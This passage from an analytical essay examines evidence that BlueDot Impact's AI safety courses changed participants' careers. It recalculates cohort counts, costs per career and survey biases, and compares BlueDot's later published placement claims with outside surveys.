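Erwan gives the later share as 37 per cent of 342, but 123 out of 342 is 36 per cent. Erwan does not explain the difference. Staff may have left a few people they could not trace out of the total, since 123 is 37 per cent of any total from 329 to 336. Or they may have calculated the percentage from an earlier count of 125 to 128 people and not updated it. The one-point difference does not affect the argument.

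The base of 342 matters more, because it is the number of people offered a place. BlueDot did not know who attended in 2022, so some of the 123 "alumni" may have come to one session or none. Counting everyone offered a place avoids inflating the success rate by leaving out dropouts. But without attendance records, staff could not check whether people who finished the course were more likely to enter the field than people who left early.

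The increase of 105 is also a net figure, so it equals the number of people who entered the field only if all 18 of the original workers were still in it. If three had left, 108 people would have entered.

### The 20 and the 85

Erwan groups the 105 people by what they wrote when they applied. Twenty had expressed no interest in an AI safety career, and he believes most of them would not be in the field without the course, though in his conclusion he says this of all 20. The other 85 already wanted such a career and had tentative plans for pursuing one. He says they described in the survey how the course helped them find good roles sooner and do better in them.

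The 20 include people who had planned a different career and people who had done no career planning. Someone with no plans who applies for a course on AI alignment already has some interest in the subject and might have entered the field anyway. Some of the 85 might have given up on their plans if they had not met other people with the same aim. The number of careers the course changed could therefore be higher or lower than 20.

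Erwan divides the 324 people who were not yet in the field into those who had wanted to join it and those who had not, and gives the number who succeeded from each group but not the size of either group. If 170 had wanted to join, half of them succeeded, compared with 13 per cent of the other 154. If 290 had, 29 per cent of them succeeded, compared with 59 per cent of the rest, which would be strange and would suggest that staff had misread the application forms.

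### What each career cost

Erwan puts the cost at roughly £440 per student, or about £150,000 for the 342 students. That is about £1,430 for each of all 105 people, or about £7,500 for each of the 20.

He does not say whether a "student" is anyone offered a place, anyone who started or anyone who finished. The table shows how much the definition matters, using the 400 participants BlueDot Impact reports for its first course of 2022 and BlueDot's usual completion rate of about 75 per cent.

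| Who counts as a student | Students | Total cost | Cost per person if the course gets credit for all 105 | Cost per person if it gets credit for 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone with an offer | 342 | £150,000 | £1,430 | £7,500 |
| Only those who finished | 257 | £113,000 | £1,080 | £5,600 |
| BlueDot's later figure | 400 | £176,000 | £1,680 | £8,800 |

Counting 105 people instead of 20 changes the answer by a factor of five, while the uncertainty about who counts as a student changes it by less than a factor of two. None of the figures includes the participants' own time.

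The course deserves some credit for the 85 if it helped them start sooner. If they started three months earlier on average, the field gained about 21 years of work. At a total cost of £150,000, that is about £7,100 per year of work, even if the course changed none of the other 20 careers. The three months are only an illustration, because Erwan does not estimate how much time people saved.

On any of these assumptions the course was cheap, as long as it caused a reasonable share of the changes.

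### What might have happened anyway

Other things would also have raised the count between 2022 and 2024. The field grew, especially after ChatGPT came out, and Erwan writes that graduates had far more opportunities by 2024. Anyone who was a student in January 2022 also had two years to finish a degree and look for a first job.

The applicants were already unusual in volunteering for weeks of reading about AI alignment. Staff turned away only about a quarter of them, so their choice to apply probably mattered more than staff selection. In its call for the 2023 round, BlueDot Impact expected 25 to 50 per cent of participants to come from outside its target backgrounds, so at least half would fit them.

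The survey is also biased because people whose AI safety careers were going well had more reason to answer, and respondents knew that the organisation asking had taught them for free. Their answers are Erwan's main evidence that the course sped up the other 85 careers.

A graduate who gets a job may also displace another candidate. If an employer has one vacancy and two good candidates, a course that helps one of them get the job adds little to the field. It adds more when employers cannot fill a post, or when graduates start projects that would not otherwise exist.

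One of BlueDot's founders has conceded that people take a course because they are already interested, so nobody can know which steps they would have taken without it. Staff can't know this for any one person, but they can estimate it for a group by following similar people who did not take the course. The 108 applicants who received no offer were the obvious group to follow. BlueDot already had their forms, and looking them up would have added about a third to the work of looking up the other 342.

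If 20 of the 108 had entered the field by 2024, and none had been in it at the start, that would be 19 per cent, compared with 32 per cent of the 324 people with offers who were not yet in the field. The gap (14 points before rounding) would amount to about 45 careers, at roughly £3,300 each. With so few people in the comparison, chance alone could put the true number of careers anywhere between about 16 and 74.

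Even this comparison would have been imperfect. Staff presumably accepted the more promising applicants, who were more likely to enter the field anyway, so the gap between accepted and rejected applicants would overstate the course's effect. But some rejected applicants probably read Ngo's public curriculum on their own. If it helped them, the gap would measure only what the discussions added to the reading.

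### BlueDot's later figures

BlueDot has since published only totals and a percentage, without describing how it counted.

| Date | People trained | Where graduates went |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Over 2,000 graduates of AI safety courses | No count |
| 2025 | About 5,000 | Around 1,000 in "high-impact jobs" |
| Spring 2026 | Over 7,000 | "Hundreds" at Anthropic, DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute |
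| Late 2026 | Over 10,000 | "100s" working on making AI go well |

The March 2024 row comes from a BlueDot Impact summary that quotes grateful participants. The 2025 figure comes from a BlueDot Impact job advert that also described a plan to place 1,000 people in high-impact roles that year. That would have brought the total to about 2,000, but by late 2026 BlueDot Impact was claiming only hundreds, although it had trained twice as many people.

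The simplest explanation is that the definition changed. "High-impact jobs" could include biosecurity and general policy work, which "making AI go well" leaves out. BlueDot Impact's spring 2026 claim, made in a profile for job seekers, is hard to take literally because it would mean that most of those hundreds of people work at three of the roughly 25 employers BlueDot lists.

Since at least March 2026, BlueDot Impact has also claimed on its home page that 25 per cent of graduates "land impactful roles within six months of completing a course". A quarter of 10,000 people is 2,500, far more than "100s". Even if only half of the 10,000 had finished a course at least six months earlier, the figure would be 1,250. On the same page, BlueDot says that only a few thousand people in the world are working to make AI go well.

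The percentage could still be accurate for one recent group, for people who answered a survey, or under a broad definition of "impactful". BlueDot does not say which of these applies, whether a short fellowship counts, or whether it excludes people who already had such a role when they applied.

BlueDot Impact now pays some people to work full-time on moving into AI safety or biosecurity. Its *Career Transition Grants* reports $5.3 million spread over 84 grants, an average of about $63,000. A grant holder may count as working on AI safety because BlueDot is paying them to do it. Any estimate of what such a career cost would have to include the grant, and the average grant is more than six times the £7,500 figure for 2022.

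BlueDot's main funder supports its careers work with a large grant. Good Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, lists $25.6 million over three years for BlueDot's work on building the AI safety workforce, recommended by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). To match a cost of £7,500 per career change, the grant would have to bring roughly 900 extra people a year into a field that BlueDot Impact put at about 2,000 people in total in 2025. The funder may well accept a higher cost or value other results, so the size of the grant is not evidence that the courses change careers at the 2022 rate.

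### Surveys by other organisations

A funder can avoid some of these biases by asking people in the field what influenced them before mentioning any particular programme. Open Philanthropy did this in a 2020 survey of people doing, or interested in, work to protect the long-term future, a category that includes AI safety. Rose, who ran the survey, chose people who were likely to have been influenced fairly recently, and asked each of them far more questions than most surveys do.

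Respondents first listed anything since their early teens that had increased the good they expected to do, compared with peers of similar ability and background. They then picked the four most important and considered whether something else would have had a similar effect. They made 867 choices in total, so at least 217 people answered. Just under half of the choices clearly involved effective altruism or related ideas and communities. The rest included a supportive family and a generally altruistic outlook.

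Rose waited until after this to show respondents a list of 34 organisations, publications and meeting places. They rated how much each had helped or hindered them and named the top three. Rose turned the ratings into points, and no item received more than 10 per cent of the total. An organisation central to someone's career may therefore deserve only a small part of the credit for it.

The survey took place before the first Cambridge pilot, so it cannot show what BlueDot's courses did. Its method would still suit a study of those courses, because a former participant might mention a friend, a book and a university group before the course came up. A serious limit is that Rose surveyed only people whom Open Philanthropy expected to do a great deal of good. The survey therefore provides no information about people who had the same influences and never entered the field. Respondents also knew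 that Open Philanthropy could see their names, which is partly why Rose advised readers to mostly ignore its high ranking.

More recent evidence comes from *Survey results*, for which the careers organisation 80,000 Hours questioned 38 people who run leading AI safety organisations. BlueDot's courses came first among the programmes that several of them recommended for gaining skills, ahead of MATS and several fellowships. This is the best outside evidence that the courses help people get hired. But 80,000 Hours does not say how many leaders named each programme, and the leaders were advising job seekers, not reporting how their own staff had entered the field.

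### What a job shows about critique

Employers hire people for many reasons besides their ability to judge research. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports that several leaders thought a BlueDot course or a fellowship could give talented people, or those with one to three years of relevant experience, enough knowledge of AI to be hired. They made an exception for technical research, which depends most on finding flaws in experiments.

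These employers had the most trouble finding potential chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who know about AI. A graduate could meet any of these needs without being able to spot a missing comparison in a paper. The leaders also advised people to attend events and get to know others in the field, which helps them hear about vacancies but has little to do with judging evidence.

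A research job is better evidence, especially if the employer asked candidates to assess a paper. But a machine learning researcher who took the course may have learned to assess papers during a doctorate.

Career figures can also make a good result look like a failure. BlueDot's placement rate rises when a participant accepts the case for AI risk and joins a safety organisation, but not when a participant finds a real gap in that case and goes back to a job in medicine.

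When BlueDot's staff checked on alumni's careers in 2024, they read the alumni's blog posts. They could also have asked an outside researcher to find criticism of AI safety research in those posts and judge how sound it was, whether or not the writer had entered the field.
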